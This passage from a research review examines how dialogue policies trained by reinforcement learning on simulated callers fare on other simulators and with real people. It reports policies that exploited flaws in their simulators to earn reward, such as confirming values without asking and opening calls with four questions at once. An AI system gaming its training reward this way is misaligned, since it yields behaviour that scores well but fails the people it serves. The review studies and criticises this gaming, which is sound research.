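The recordings were the 697 Communicator calls that Georgila and colleagues also used. They came from four hand-written flight-booking systems, built by AT&T, BBN, Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and SRI. These systems kept control of the conversation and mostly asked for one thing at a time.

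The simulators were the bigram, Levin and Pietquin designs. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a companion paper by Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, explains how they had to change the designs to fit real data. The corpus contained too many cities to estimate a separate probability for each, so all three simulators chose only the type of act and the slot at random, and took the value from a goal drawn at the start of the call. Even the bigram caller in this experiment therefore kept to one destination. Pietquin had set his probabilities by hand, but here they came from the corpus and depended on a few facts, such as whether the caller had already given a slot. All three learned from the recogniser's output, as did Georgila and colleagues' 2006 simulators, so they needed no separate error model.

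In the companion paper, Schatzmann, Georgila and Young also measured how realistic the simulators were. They set aside a tenth of the calls, gave each simulator the system's turns from those calls, and compared its replies with the real callers' replies. Precision is the percentage of simulated acts that also appeared in the real reply, and recall is the percentage of real acts that the simulator produced.

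| Simulator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 18% | 22% |
| Levin | 38% | 32% |
| Pietquin | 40% | 33% |

These scores understate how realistic the simulators are, because real callers answer the same question in different ways and a plausible reply can count as wrong. The scores are still useful for ranking the simulators. The Levin and Pietquin simulators are the "good" ones in the 2005 experiment, but they were good only compared with the bigram simulator, and they were very close to each other.

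The policies had to fill and confirm four slots, with the 81 states, 256 actions and reward described earlier (+20 for a completed booking and −1 for every system action). Three rules blocked pointless actions. The system could not confirm a slot whose value it did not know, request a slot whose value it already had, or request or confirm a slot that was already confirmed. An unknown slot therefore left two options (request it or leave it out), a known slot left three, and a confirmed slot left one. With these 6 combinations of status and option per slot, the four slots had 6^4 = 1,296 state-action pairs, down from 20,736. The algorithm had to learn only when to confirm, whether to do so explicitly or implicitly, and how many slots to deal with in one turn.

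Schatzmann and colleagues also increased training from 100,000 cycles to a million, and no policy changed, so stopping too early cannot explain the strange behaviour they found later.

For the tests they used a different scoring rule:

score = 25 × (slots filled) + 25 × (slots confirmed) − (number of system actions)

A perfect call scores a little under 200. Unlike the training reward, this rule gives credit for a partly completed booking. The researchers had kept partial credit out of training because it would have hinted at how to do the task. The published rule does not cover whether the value in a slot is the one the caller wanted.

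They could score the four hand-written systems by applying the same rule to the recorded calls. They cut off each recording at the first flight offer so that the systems would not lose points for going on to book hotels and cars. They also excluded calls about trips with several legs, which left 643 calls.

### The scores

On its own simulator, the bigram policy scored 129.9 ± 6.0 (the mean and its standard error, over 100 simulated dialogues). This was 20% higher than the 108.2 ± 4.3 scored by the best hand-written system, BBN's. The Levin and Pietquin policies scored higher still on their own simulators. Under the usual method of evaluation, which tests a policy on the simulator it was trained on, all three policies would have counted as successes.

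The 20% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, even without a test on another simulator, because it compares the bigram policy's score with simulated callers to BBN's score with real ones. If the simulated callers were easier to deal with, that difference counts as an improvement in the policy. Paek also objected that in comparisons of this kind, nobody had tuned the hand-written systems to the score. BBN's designers had no reason to aim for the 25 points given for each confirmed slot.

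Schatzmann and colleagues also reported each policy's expected return at the start of a call, as estimated by its own Q-values. The figures were 9.01 for the Pietquin policy, 7.43 for the Levin policy and 4.64 for the bigram policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, a booking that takes five system actions has a return of about 9.0, and one that takes eight has a return of about 3.9. The researchers took the order of the policies as confirmation that better simulators lead to more efficient policies. But each figure describes a policy's performance with its own simulated callers, so more helpful callers would also raise it.

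All three policies did about equally well on the bigram simulator, with no statistically significant differences between them. On the Pietquin simulator, however, the bigram policy scored 62.9 ± 14.3, less than half its score on its own simulator and clearly worse than the good hand-written systems. It also did badly on the Levin simulator. For their 2006 survey, Schatzmann and colleagues recomputed the comparison on a larger dataset and found the same pattern.

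### Confirming without asking

The bigram policy failed because of how it confirmed slots. An implicit confirmation normally comes with a question about another slot, as in "And on what date do you want to go to New York?" A caller who hears the right city just gives the date.

In many states, the bigram policy did only half of this. It mentioned the value and asked nothing, as if the system had said "You want to go to New York" and waited. The policy learned to do this as follows:

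1. The recorded systems often confirmed one slot implicitly and requested another in the same turn. The callers answered the request.
2. The bigram simulator learns which user acts follow each individual system act. It therefore linked the callers' answers to the implicit confirmation as well as to the request.
3. During training, Q-learning tried turns that contained an implicit confirmation and nothing else. The simulated caller replied anyway, because in this simulator every system act triggers a user act.
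4. The reply let the system mark the slot as confirmed, which brought the +20 closer. The Q-value of confirming without asking went up, and the policy kept doing it.
5. With the Pietquin simulator, the same turn usually got no reply, especially if the value was correct. The system still had the slot down as unconfirmed.

A policy of this kind bases each action only on the current state. If the caller says nothing, the state stays the same, so the policy repeats the same statement until the caller responds or hangs up.

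The published figures suggest that some calls got stuck like this for a very long time. If 14.3 is a standard error, as it is for the other scores, then the scores of the 100 dialogues had a standard deviation of about 143. Since no dialogue can score more than 200, a mean of 62.9 with that spread requires at least one dialogue to have scored below −80, which takes more than 80 system actions.

An example shows how a single wrong probability can have this effect. Suppose that only one slot is left to confirm, each attempt loses 1 point, and success earns 20. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the system needs 1/p attempts on average, so its expected return (without discounting) is 20 − 1/p. The probabilities below are invented. An explicit question works only 80% of the time with both kinds of caller, because some answers are "no" or unintelligible.

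| Callers | Action | p | Average number of attempts | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Implicit confirmation alone | 0.9 | 1.11 | 18.89 |
| Simulated | Explicit confirmation | 0.8 | 1.25 | 18.75 |
| Real | Implicit confirmation alone | 0.1 | 10 | 10.00 |
| Real | Explicit confirmation | 0.8 | 1.25 | 18.75 |

Confirming without asking scores 0.14 points better in simulation but 8.75 points worse with real callers. Q-learning ultimately chooses the action with the highest value, however narrow the margin, so an error that barely changes the simulated score can cause a large loss with real callers. The policy would still make this mistake if the rest of the simulator were perfect.

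Real callers would probably behave more like the Pietquin simulator, although the experiment didn't test the policy on people. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young found that callers in the corpus very often said nothing in response to an implicit confirmation or an apology, and that the bigram simulator's callers talked too much as a result. But some of the damage probably came from how the system handled silence. A designer could reasonably have the system treat silence after "You want to go to New York" as agreement and move on. The system in the experiment apparently waited for a reply, so silence did more harm than necessary.

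### Asking for everything at once

All three policies, including the two trained on the better simulators, opened the call by requesting all four slots in one turn. Averaged over all states, they requested more than 90% of the slots that were still unknown. The hand-written systems requested between 24% and 43%.

No system in the corpus asked four questions at once, so the corpus contained no evidence of how people react when one does. The simulators had learned how often callers supply a slot when the system requests it, from calls in which it requested little else. A simulated caller therefore treated each of the four requests more or less as if it were the only one, and the policy got four answers in one turn.

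The 2006 survey includes an even more extreme example. The system asks where the caller is flying from and to, on what date, at what time, with which airline, and whether they want a window or an aisle seat. The simulated caller answers all six questions in order.

Schatzmann and colleagues expected that real callers' long answers would be harder to recognise, that there would be more misunderstandings, and that more callers would hang up.

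The errors and hang-ups probably matter more here than callers' reluctance to answer four questions. Suppose a caller asked for one slot supplies it 90% of the time, so a single question fills 0.9 slots per turn. If the system asks for four slots and gets each with probability q, it fills 4q slots per turn, which is more than 0.9 whenever q is above 0.225. A caller who answers only one of the four questions gives q = 0.25. A policy that is penalized 1 point per turn therefore loses nothing by asking for all four slots, even when callers ignore most of the questions. To discourage the four-slot opening, a simulator has to include garbled answers, wrong values and callers who give up.

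Pietquin and Renals had already taken a step in this direction in *ASR System Modeling for Automatic Evaluation and Optimization of Dialogue Systems* (2002). They trained a policy to sell computers, using a simulation that included a model of the speech recogniser. The model gave each item in the caller's answer a confidence score and multiplied these to score the whole answer. If every item has a score of 0.9, an answer with one item scores 0.9 and an answer with four scores only 0.66. The reward rose with confidence, so the policy had less to gain from long answers. The model also gave different kinds of information different error rates, and the policy learned to favour questions whose answers are easy to recognise. It tended to ask for the memory size, which is a number, before the brand. Without the recogniser model, it favoured neither. However, the chance of mishearing an item still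 did not depend on how many other items were in the answer.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people prefer narrower questions. Frampton and Lemon describe two projects that learned from conversations with real users, one using a train timetable system and the other a system that read out email. In both, the results favoured letting the system lead the conversation rather than the user. Neither project tested a turn containing four questions, so this evidence supports the Cambridge group's suspicion but doesn't confirm it.

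The survey says that the policies would "of course" do much worse with people than in simulation, which is a very plausible prediction but not a measured result. The researchers identified both confirming without asking and the four-slot opening, and explained how the policy had learned them. They measured a large loss on another simulator for confirming without asking, but nobody measured a loss for the four-slot opening.

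### What related simulators can and cannot reveal

The test showed no loss from opening with four questions because all three simulators answered four questions as readily as one. It revealed that the bigram policy confirmed without asking only because the Pietquin simulator was often silent where the bigram simulator replied. Schatzmann and colleagues found the four-slot opening by reading the policies, and recognised it as a problem because they knew that real callers answer four questions less readily than one.

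More simulators would not necessarily have helped, because these three all used the same 697 calls, coding scheme, random goals, and recognition errors. If a corpus contains almost no turns with several questions, any simulator fitted to it must extrapolate how callers respond to them. A fourth simulator would have exposed the four-slot opening only if its designer had suspected the problem and written in a penalty by hand.

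This matters for the paper's most optimistic conclusion, that a policy trained on a good simulator "generalises" because it still does well on a poor one. The result is real, but for several reasons it is weak evidence of generalisation.

The bigram simulator was a very easy test. Its simulated callers reply to everything, and all three policies scored about the same with them, so the test could not distinguish the best policy from the worst. The other relevant comparison is between the Levin and Pietquin simulators, but the Pietquin simulator is an extension of the Levin one, and their precision and recall are within about two percentage points of each other. A policy trained on one therefore faces similar conditions when tested on the other. The experiment had only one poor simulator and two closely related better ones, with one policy trained on each, which is limited evidence for a general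 rule about simulators.

The asymmetry might also have more to do with strictness than with realism. If simulated callers respond only to proper questions, a policy must learn to ask them, and it will then also work with callers who respond to anything. A policy trained on undemanding callers doesn't need to learn this. The same pattern would appear if the stricter simulator were unrealistically strict. For example, if its callers hung up whenever the system asked for two slots in the same turn, a policy trained on them would be slow but would succeed on all three of the Cambridge simulators. The comparison would then make this unrealistic simulator look like a good one to train on.

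Later work also found that more realistic simulators do not always train better policies. In *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, Ai, Tetreault and Litman found that when there is little data, a simulator that explored many situations more or less at random trained policies as well as or better than a more complex one.

Paek nevertheless repeated the optimistic conclusion within a year, writing that "fortunately" policies learned with a good simulator still do well on a poor one. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* goes further and infers that a policy that does well on every simulator is likely to do better with real users. The four-slot opening is a counterexample to this reasoning if the Cambridge group was right about it. The Levin and Pietquin policies both used that opening and did well on the other simulators,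 but the group expected it to cause trouble with real users. A good score on several simulators is stronger evidence of how a policy will do with real users when the simulators come from different data and make different assumptions about callers.

*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) cites the 2005 paper, together with a later one, for the observation that policies fitted too closely to one simulator may fail with another simulator or with real humans. The 2005 experiment supports only the part about other simulators, because it involved no new conversations with people.

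### Checking the policies against recorded calls

Schatzmann and colleagues wanted to test their policies on people but thought it would be too expensive, so they used the 643 recorded calls from real users instead. None of the systems in those calls had followed a learned policy, so the researchers examined whether calls went better when the system happened to act more like a learned policy would.

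For every system action in a recorded call, they looked up where it stood in the learned policy's ranking of actions for that state. An action scored 1 if the policy ranked it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The similarity of the call to the policy is the average:

Sim = (1/n) × Σ 1/rank(action i)

where n is the number of system actions. A call with three actions that the policy ranked first, second and fourth has a similarity of (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. They then calculated the correlation between similarity and the call's score under the 25-point rule.

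| Policy trained on | Correlation with score | Share of variation in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pietquin simulator | 0.28 | 8% |
| Levin simulator | 0.21 | 4% |
| Bigram simulator | 0.16 | 3% |

The order matches that of the simulators, which is encouraging. To check that this did not depend on the definition of similarity, the researchers tried two others, one using the Q-values themselves and one counting how many acts the recorded turn shared with the policy's top-ranked action. The correlations were positive in every case, and the Pietquin policy always came first.

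Schatzmann and colleagues dismissed the bigram policy's 0.16 as not statistically significant because it was below a cut-off of 0.195. That cut-off seems to be a mistake. It is right for a sample of about 100 calls, but for 643 calls it should be about 0.08, well below 0.16. If the cut-off was wrong, the bigram policy passed the check, even though it had just failed on the Levin and Pietquin simulators.

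A bigger problem is that the correlation may reflect differences between the calls more than the quality of the policy. At the start of a call, when four slots are unknown, the system has eleven possible turns that request two or more of them. If a learned policy prefers all eleven to a single question, the single question ranks twelfth at best and scores no more than 0.08. Near the end, when only one slot is left to confirm, the system has just three permitted actions, and any of them scores at least 0.33. A call that goes smoothly quickly reaches these later states, where similarity scores are higher, while a call with a bad line stays in the early ones. Similarity would then rise with success even if the policy's preferred actions were useless.

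The strongest correlation in the paper was 0.58, between similarity to the Pietquin policy and the score among 132 calls to the CMU system alone. But that system presumably followed the same rules in every call, so if it acted more like the learned policy in some calls than in others, this was mostly because those calls had gone differently.

The check also cannot assess actions that the recorded systems never took. Schatzmann and colleagues hoped it would show that a policy "is not merely exploiting the short-comings" of its simulator, but cautioned that it might not predict performance in the field. The Pietquin policy, which had the highest correlation of the three, opened every call with four questions at once. No call in the corpus began that way, so the recordings contained no evidence against that opening.

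## Later tests on simulators not used in training

In the 2005 Cambridge experiment, the policy trained on the least realistic simulator did badly on the more realistic ones. Two years later, an experiment at the University of Pittsburgh had the opposite result. A policy trained on deliberately unrealistic simulated students beat one trained on realistic ones when both were tested on the realistic students. That experiment and two others, at Edinburgh and Cambridge, tested policies on simulators not used to train them, but none of the three tested those policies on people.

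### Random students

Ai and colleagues worked with a spoken physics tutoring system that asks a question, judges whether the student's answer is correct, and gives feedback. Strong feedback states clearly whether the answer was right, while weak feedback makes no comment or sounds slightly doubtful ("well"). In the recordings, the strength of the feedback correlated with how certain the students sounded. The researchers wanted a policy that chose between strong and weak feedback so that students would sound certain as often as possible. They left the rest of the hand-written tutor unchanged.

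They had 130 dialogues with 26 students. Their three simulators all reused the students' recorded answers and differed in how they picked one:

- The probabilistic simulator used the frequencies in the corpus. For each question and type of feedback, it looked up how often students had been correct or incorrect, and certain or not, and drew one of the four combinations accordingly.
- The restricted random simulator gave the four combinations equal probability.
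- The total random simulator picked any answer from the whole corpus, whatever the question.

The researchers ran 40,000 dialogues between each simulator and the original tutor, and learned a policy from each set. They then tested every policy in 500 dialogues with the probabilistic simulator. They tried two rewards. The all-or-nothing reward was +100 if the student's share of certain answers was above the median and −100 if it was below. The graded reward was the percentage of certain answers. The table gives the results for the simpler of two state definitions, which recorded only whether the current answer was correct and the percentage of incorrect answers so far.

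| Policy trained on | All-or-nothing reward: dialogues above median | All-or-nothing reward: average certainty | Graded reward: dialogues above median | Graded reward: average certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic simulator | 222 | 36.3% | 197 | 40.8% |
| Total random simulator | 192 | 36.3% | 188 | 40.2% |
| Restricted random simulator | 390 | 46.1% | 309 | 40.2% |
| Original hand-written tutor | 250 | 35.2% | 250 | 35.2% |

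With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy trained on the probabilistic simulator did worse than the original tutor on the measure it was trained to improve, even though being tested on the same simulated students should have given it an advantage. The restricted random policy had the most dialogues above the median with both rewards and both state definitions. Its advantage in average certainty was much less consistent, and was significant only with the all-or-nothing reward and the simpler states. With the graded reward, all three policies beat the original tutor's average certainty by about the same amount.

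If a policy performs worse than another policy on the simulator it was trained on, the learning algorithm has failed to find the best policy for that simulator. Ai and colleagues suspected that sparse data caused the failure. About 26% of the possible states never occurred in the recorded dialogues. A simulator fitted to those dialogues therefore rarely reached these states, and the algorithm had little evidence about what to do in them.

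Of the states that came up often in the test, 76% had also been common in training with the restricted random simulator, compared with 70% for the probabilistic simulator and 65% for the total random one. The total random simulator's students got 90% of their answers wrong, so the tutor kept going through long series of corrections that hardly ever occurred in the test. The restricted random simulator's students were right half the time, close to the real students' 60%.

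A difference between 76% and 70% seems small for such a large gap in results. These percentages also imply that the researchers divided the states quite finely, but a later description of the simpler definition has only four states (a correct or incorrect answer, combined with a high or low success rate so far). If there were only four, 40,000 dialogues would be more than enough to cover them, so sparse data could not explain the result.

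The Pittsburgh setup also made random students unusually useful. The algorithm learned from conversations with the old tutor, whose actions depended largely on the students' answers, so the tutor's actions varied little unless the answers did. In the 2005 Cambridge experiment, Q-learning tried out system actions at random. Randomness in the simulator probably matters less when the learning algorithm varies the system's actions in this way.

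Ai (2009), in *User Simulation for Spoken Dialog System Development*, repeated the comparison with a different test simulator. Its simulated students were more consistent in what they knew, and human judges had ranked it as the most realistic of Ai's earlier simulators. The restricted random policy did even better this time, with 413 of 500 dialogues above the median. The other policies had between 183 and 240, and the one with 240 had been trained on the test simulator.

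Ai tested whether the restricted random simulator helped only because its students were weaker than real ones, since a tutor trained on weak students might be able to handle any student. Ai lowered the success rate of one of the realistic simulators from 60% to 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. The resulting policies had between 202 and 233 dialogues above the median, so weaker students alone did not help.

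Policies learned directly from the recordings, without any simulator, did worst. Those learned from corpora of 100, 130 and 230 dialogues scored 137, 182 and 152. This supports the view that the recordings were too few to learn from, although the policies trained on realistic simulators also scored below the original tutor's 250. The 2007 paper described plans for tests with human subjects as well as other simulators, but Ai's follow-up to this comparison used only simulated students.

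### Noisy lines and uncooperative callers

Designers of a telephone system may not know before it goes into service how noisy the calls will be or how helpful the callers will be. Lemon and Liu (2007), in *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*, trained policies for different conditions and then tested them with the conditions swapped. An earlier Edinburgh study had got good results from training a policy on a 4-gram simulator and testing it on a 5-gram one, and vice versa. But both simulators came from the same corpus, and Lemon and Liu wanted training and testing to differ more.

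Lemon and Liu's system had three slots to fill. The cooperative caller was a bigram simulator fitted to the Communicator calls. The uncooperative caller chose among all possible acts with equal probability, so it was as likely to say nothing as to answer the question. Lemon and Liu used it as one end of a range of behaviour and didn't intend it to be realistic.

Noise affected only the reward, not what the system heard:

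reward = completion value − (turn penalty × length of dialogue)

The completion value is the percentage probability that the results given to the caller include what the caller wanted. With low noise, a confirmed slot was always right and an unconfirmed one was right 80% of the time. The paper gives no corresponding figures for high noise. Each policy was trained on about 8,000 dialogues, and each test used 1,000. The table shows average rewards with a turn penalty of 5. The best score for each test condition is in bold.

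| Tested on | Trained on cooperative, low noise | Trained on cooperative, high noise | Trained on uncooperative, low noise | Trained on uncooperative, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, low noise | 73.66 | **74.72** | 54.86 | 54.48 |
| Cooperative, high noise | 49.64 | **50.08** | 21.07 | 25.36 |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 23.67 | 27.84 | 37.62 | **39.37** |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 9.99 | **14.40** | 8.93 | 10.22 |

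Training with high noise did not reduce performance in low noise. With cooperative callers, the high-noise policy scored about one point higher than the low-noise policy in low noise. It also scored slightly higher in high noise, but that difference was not significant. With uncooperative callers, the high-noise policy scored higher at both noise levels. Lemon and Liu therefore recommended training for high noise when the conditions are unknown.

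Policies trained on the same type of caller differed by less than two points when tested on that type. A rough calculation suggests why. If errors in the three slots are independent, the chance that three unconfirmed slots are all correct in low noise is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Confirming the slots one by one raises this to 64%, 80% and 100%, so each confirmation gains between 13 and 20 points and loses 5 points per turn. With a caller who usually answers, confirming every slot is therefore worthwhile even in low noise, and more so in higher noise. Policies transfer easily between the two noise levels because both mostly require the same policy.

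The type of caller mattered much more. Policies trained on uncooperative callers scored about 55 with cooperative callers in low noise, almost 20 points below the policies trained on cooperative callers. In high noise they scored half as much or less. Policies trained on cooperative callers lost 10 to 16 points with uncooperative callers in low noise, but one of them had the best score of all in high noise.

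Lemon and Liu concluded almost the reverse, that policies trained on uncooperative users do well with cooperative users "but not vice versa". The policy trained on uncooperative callers in low noise did score higher with cooperative callers (54.86) than with uncooperative ones (37.62). But every policy scored higher with cooperative callers at the same noise level, because they are easier to deal with. It is fairer to compare policies tested on the same callers, and in that comparison the ones trained on uncooperative callers came last. Two years later, Ai repeated Lemon and Liu's conclusion, describing the callers as novices and experts, and gave it as the reason for checking whether weak students were better for training.

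Only one of the four policies performed best in the condition it was trained for, so, as in Pittsburgh, the algorithm can't have found the best policies for the other three conditions. Uncooperative callers are probably hard to learn from, because a good question and a bad one often get the same random reply.

Lemon and Liu also compared their learned policies with a hand-written one, using the same simulator for training and testing. With cooperative callers and high noise, they tried five turn penalties between 0 and 20. The learned policies did significantly better with four of them, by an average of 28%. The hand-written policy took about seven turns whatever the penalty, while the learned policies' average fell from almost nine turns to three as the penalty rose. Some of the gain therefore came from tuning the learned policies to each penalty but not the hand-written one, which was Paek's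 objection to such comparisons.

### Fitting 23 decisions to recorded dialogues

The simulated users in Pittsburgh and Edinburgh had no goals. *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation* (Keizer, Gašić and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar test with agenda-based simulated callers looking for hotels, bars and restaurants. Schatzmann and colleagues had already used expectation-maximisation to fit 400 probabilities for this type of simulator, but their method was hard to extend to callers who change their goals during a call.

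Keizer and colleagues kept most of the hand-written rules and identified 23 points at which a caller could reasonably do more than one thing. When the system offers a suitable restaurant, for example, the caller can accept it and ask for the phone number, or decide to look for something else. Most of these random decision points are a single choice from a list, but some repeat, so that a caller who has mentioned one constraint may add more until a random decision ends the turn. The 23 points had 27 parameters in total.

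The researchers estimated these from dialogues between people and a POMDP system:

1. They worked out each caller's goal from the whole dialogue. If a caller asked for somewhere central, for example, they added area=central to the goal.
2. They gave all the options at each decision point equal probability.
3. For each recorded system act, they put the simulator in the caller's position and had it generate many replies.
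4. They kept the replies that matched what the real caller had said, and counted the decisions that had produced them.

For a single choice, the new probability of option j at decision point i is its share of the counts:

θ(i, j) = count(i, j) / Σ count(i, k)

where the sum runs over all options k. If the matching replies contain 300 decisions to accept a restaurant and 100 to look for something else, the simulator will accept 75% of the time. For a repeated decision, the probability of stopping is 1 divided by the average number of times the caller had to decide. If four matching turns needed 1, 2, 1 and 4 decisions, the average is 2 and the probability of stopping is 0.5.

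The researchers tried two methods for turns where none of the simulated replies matched the real one. Correcting the simulator's state and moving on to the next turn let them match 59% of the turns in the training data. With the second method, abandoning the rest of the dialogue, they matched only 33%. They used the second method for the policy experiments because it fitted the data better on almost every other measure.

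About two-thirds of the callers' turns therefore did not affect the parameters, and early turns in a dialogue affected them more than later turns did. The fitted simulator represents real callers only where they behaved in ways the hand-written rules already allowed.

### The cost of predictable callers

Keizer and colleagues compared the fitted simulator with a hand-set version and a deterministic one, which used the fitted probabilities but chose the most likely option at each decision point.

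On dialogues the researchers had not used for fitting, the deterministic simulator had the best precision and recall, at 51% and 44%. The fitted simulator had 44% and 37%, about the same as the hand-set one. The deterministic simulator's lead is partly due to how these measures work. If 60% of real callers accept a restaurant and 40% change their minds, a simulator that always accepts will match the real caller 60% of the time. One that accepts at random 60% of the time is more realistic, but will match only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. When the researchers compared the overall mix of simulated acts with the real mix, the fitted simulator was the closest of the three and the deterministic one was the furthest away.

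One policy was trained on the hand-set simulator, one on the deterministic simulator, and two on simulators each fitted to half of the 716 recorded dialogues. The policies were then tested on each type of simulator at 11 error rates between 0% and 50%, with 3,000 dialogues at each rate. The reward was 20 for success, minus the number of turns.

The hand-set policy did best on the hand-set simulator, and the two fitted policies did best on the fitted simulators, with little difference between them. The policy from the deterministic simulator was competitive on that simulator but did significantly worse on all the others, because its simulated callers had always made the most common choice and it had no training on the less common ones.

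Keizer and colleagues calculated how much reward each policy lost on simulators it was not trained on. For each simulator, they subtracted the policy's reward from that of the policy trained on that simulator, and averaged the differences over the three types of simulator. The fitted and hand-set policies were about equally robust, and the deterministic policy lost more. Fitting the simulator to data changed which callers the policy handled best without clearly making it more robust.

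The test also provides little evidence about simulator exploitation, because all the versions used the same agenda rules and the same type of hand-written error model. As in the 2005 experiment, the scores could not reveal unrealistic behavior that every simulator shared.

The researchers thought the fitted policies would probably do better with people, because the fitted simulator behaved more like the recorded callers, but they said only a trial with people could properly demonstrate this. *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk*, by Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues, reports a trial of the same dialogue manager. It compared different ways of using the speech recogniser's output and of generating sentences, but not policies trained on different simulators.

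### Home advantage and variation

Policies tended to do best on the simulators they were trained on, but only when the algorithm had learned enough from those simulators. This pattern is clearest in the Cambridge results. In Edinburgh, the best policy in three of the four conditions had been trained on the right type of caller, though usually not at the right noise level. The Pittsburgh policies showed no such advantage, probably because training with the realistic simulated students left too much unexplored. A policy's poor score on its own training simulator therefore suggests a problem with the training.

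Too little variation in training hurt the deterministic policy in Cambridge, and probably the policies trained on realistic students in Pittsburgh. But more randomness did not always help, since training with the total random students or the uncooperative callers also produced poor policies. The restricted random students worked better because they varied their answers without straying far from situations that came up in the test. A designer who doesn't know how people will react has to guess how much variation to include.

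Researchers now run similar tests on assistants based on large language models, using other language models as simulated users. *ATPO* (2026) reports almost the same results on a medical dialogue task when a different model simulated the patient. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), a new training method improved results on all six simulators tested, including one so strict that it accepted almost nothing from the untrained assistants. These simulators may also share unrealistic behaviour. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that a simulator fitted to recorded conversations can become unrealistic as the assistant's behaviour changes during training, and suggests refitting it to new conversations between people and the updated assistant.

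## Simulator-trained policies tested on recruited people

Trials of learned policies with people were rare at first. Lemon, Georgila and Henderson reported one in 2006, in *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*. They knew of only one earlier test, the NJFun trial, and NJFun had learned from people's calls rather than from a simulator.

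Over the next few years, groups in Edinburgh and Cambridge ran several more trials, and the learned policies usually outperformed the baselines. But some baselines were weak, one trial had no baseline, and the best-known Edinburgh policy hadn't been trained on a simulator.

### TownInfo: a policy learned from recordings

TownInfo helped visitors find a hotel, bar or restaurant by talking to them and marking places on a map. Eighteen people each carried out ten tasks, five with a learned policy and five with a hand-written one, and half of them used the learned policy first. Both policies used the same recogniser, database and screen. In one task, the subject was travelling alone on business and needed a hotel room in the middle of town at any price. After each task, subjects wrote down the name of the place the system had found and ticked a box to say whether it matched their search, so a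 task counted as successful if the subject thought it was.

| | Hand-written policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived task completion | 67.6% | 81.8% |
| Average number of system turns | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| User preference (out of 5) | 2.75 | 2.67 |

The differences in completion and length were statistically significant, but the difference in preference was not. This is odd, because one of the three statements used for the preference score was that the information had been easy to get.

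Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2005) learned the trial's policy from 697 recorded flight-booking calls and used a simulator only for testing, so the trial is not evidence that simulator training works. *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data* describes how they used the recordings to estimate the reward that tended to follow each of 70 system actions. They then tested the policy on simulated callers, which they had fitted to the same recordings.

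The exploitation problem also arises, in a different form, when policies learn from fixed recordings. In *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets*, Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2008) repeated the work with 1,683 calls to eight systems and scored the results with the same 25-point rule as the 2005 Cambridge experiment. A policy that always took the action with the highest estimated reward scored 34.9, while one that copied the most likely action in the recordings scored 138.3.

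The reward-seeking policy tended to choose end-of-call actions even at the start of a call. Henderson and colleagues suggest this happened because the recorded systems took those actions only in calls that were going well. The policy also kept asking for information that the caller had already given. No recorded system had done this, so there was no data to correct the policy's reward estimates for it.

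Their solution was to multiply the two kinds of evidence:

score(s, a) = P(a | s) × (Q(s, a) − u)

P(a | s) is the probability that one of the recorded systems would take action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the estimated reward, and u is a low reward assumed for situations that the recordings don't cover. Suppose u is 0. An action that the systems took 60% of the time, with an estimated reward of 100, scores 0.6 × 100 = 60, while an action that they took 1% of the time, with an estimated reward of 300, scores 0.01 × 300 = 3. The policy chooses the first action because the higher estimate for the second is based on very little data.

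The best combined policy scored 140.3, only two points more than the copying policy, and chose a different action about a quarter of the time. Most of its quality therefore came from imitating hand-written systems. In the 2005 version, which Lemon and colleagues cite as the source of TownInfo's policy, pure imitation did best and reinforcement learning slightly lowered the score, though Henderson and colleagues later pointed out that those results came from less accurate annotations. TownInfo may therefore mainly show that a blend of several hand-written policies can beat a single one.

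Lemon and colleagues argued that the trial agreed with their simulated results. The learned policy had earned 37% more reward than the best flight-booking system in simulation, and it earned 23.8% more than the hand-written policy with people. But the two comparisons used different tasks and baselines, so they match only in that the learned policy did better in both. Neither figure is very reliable. In the 2008 article, the lead over the best flight-booking system was 22%, and it disappeared when the researchers cut off the recorded calls at the first flight offer, where the learned policy's calls ended. BBN's system then scored 148.9, possibly because it had a better speech recogniser than most. The 23.8% comes from reported average rewards of 60.5 for the hand-written policy and 74.9 for the learned one. But the reward was 100 for a completed task minus 1 per system turn, which gives 52.7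 and 70.2 from the averages in the paper's table.

The researchers moved the policy from flights to tourism by matching slots between the two domains. For example, when the policy chose to ask for the destination city, TownInfo asked what kind of food the subject wanted. The transfer worked, which suggests that the policy had learned something general about filling slots.

The learned policy differed from the hand-written one mainly by confirming less often and sometimes moving on without filling a slot. The hand-written policy always went back to an unfilled slot, so subjects could get stuck on a question when the system repeatedly misrecognized their answer.

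Skipping slots did little harm in TownInfo because the database held just six hotels, six bars and six restaurants. At worst, the system showed all six hotels, and the subject could pick a suitable one. In a town with 600 restaurants, two filled slots would still leave about 67 options if each cut the list to a third. Lemon and colleagues expected skipping to be more of a problem with a larger database. They also conceded that a better hand-written policy could have skipped slots too, although the learned policy had drawn their attention to the idea.

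### The Hidden Information State system

The Hidden Information State system, a POMDP system built at Cambridge, keeps its probabilities manageable by grouping goals it can't yet tell apart. Its policy learned from simulated users. *Training a real-world POMDP-based Dialogue System* (Thomson, Schatzmann and colleagues) and the paper that introduced the agenda-based simulator (Schatzmann and colleagues) both report a 2007 trial of the system. The numbers of subjects, dialogues, words and successes are identical, so both papers describe the same trial.

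Forty people, some of them non-native speakers, each used the system to look for four venues in a made-up town with about 40 bars, hotels and restaurants. The word error rate was 29.8%. The system recommended a venue that met all the requirements in 145 of 160 dialogues (90.6%), after an average of 5.59 turns.

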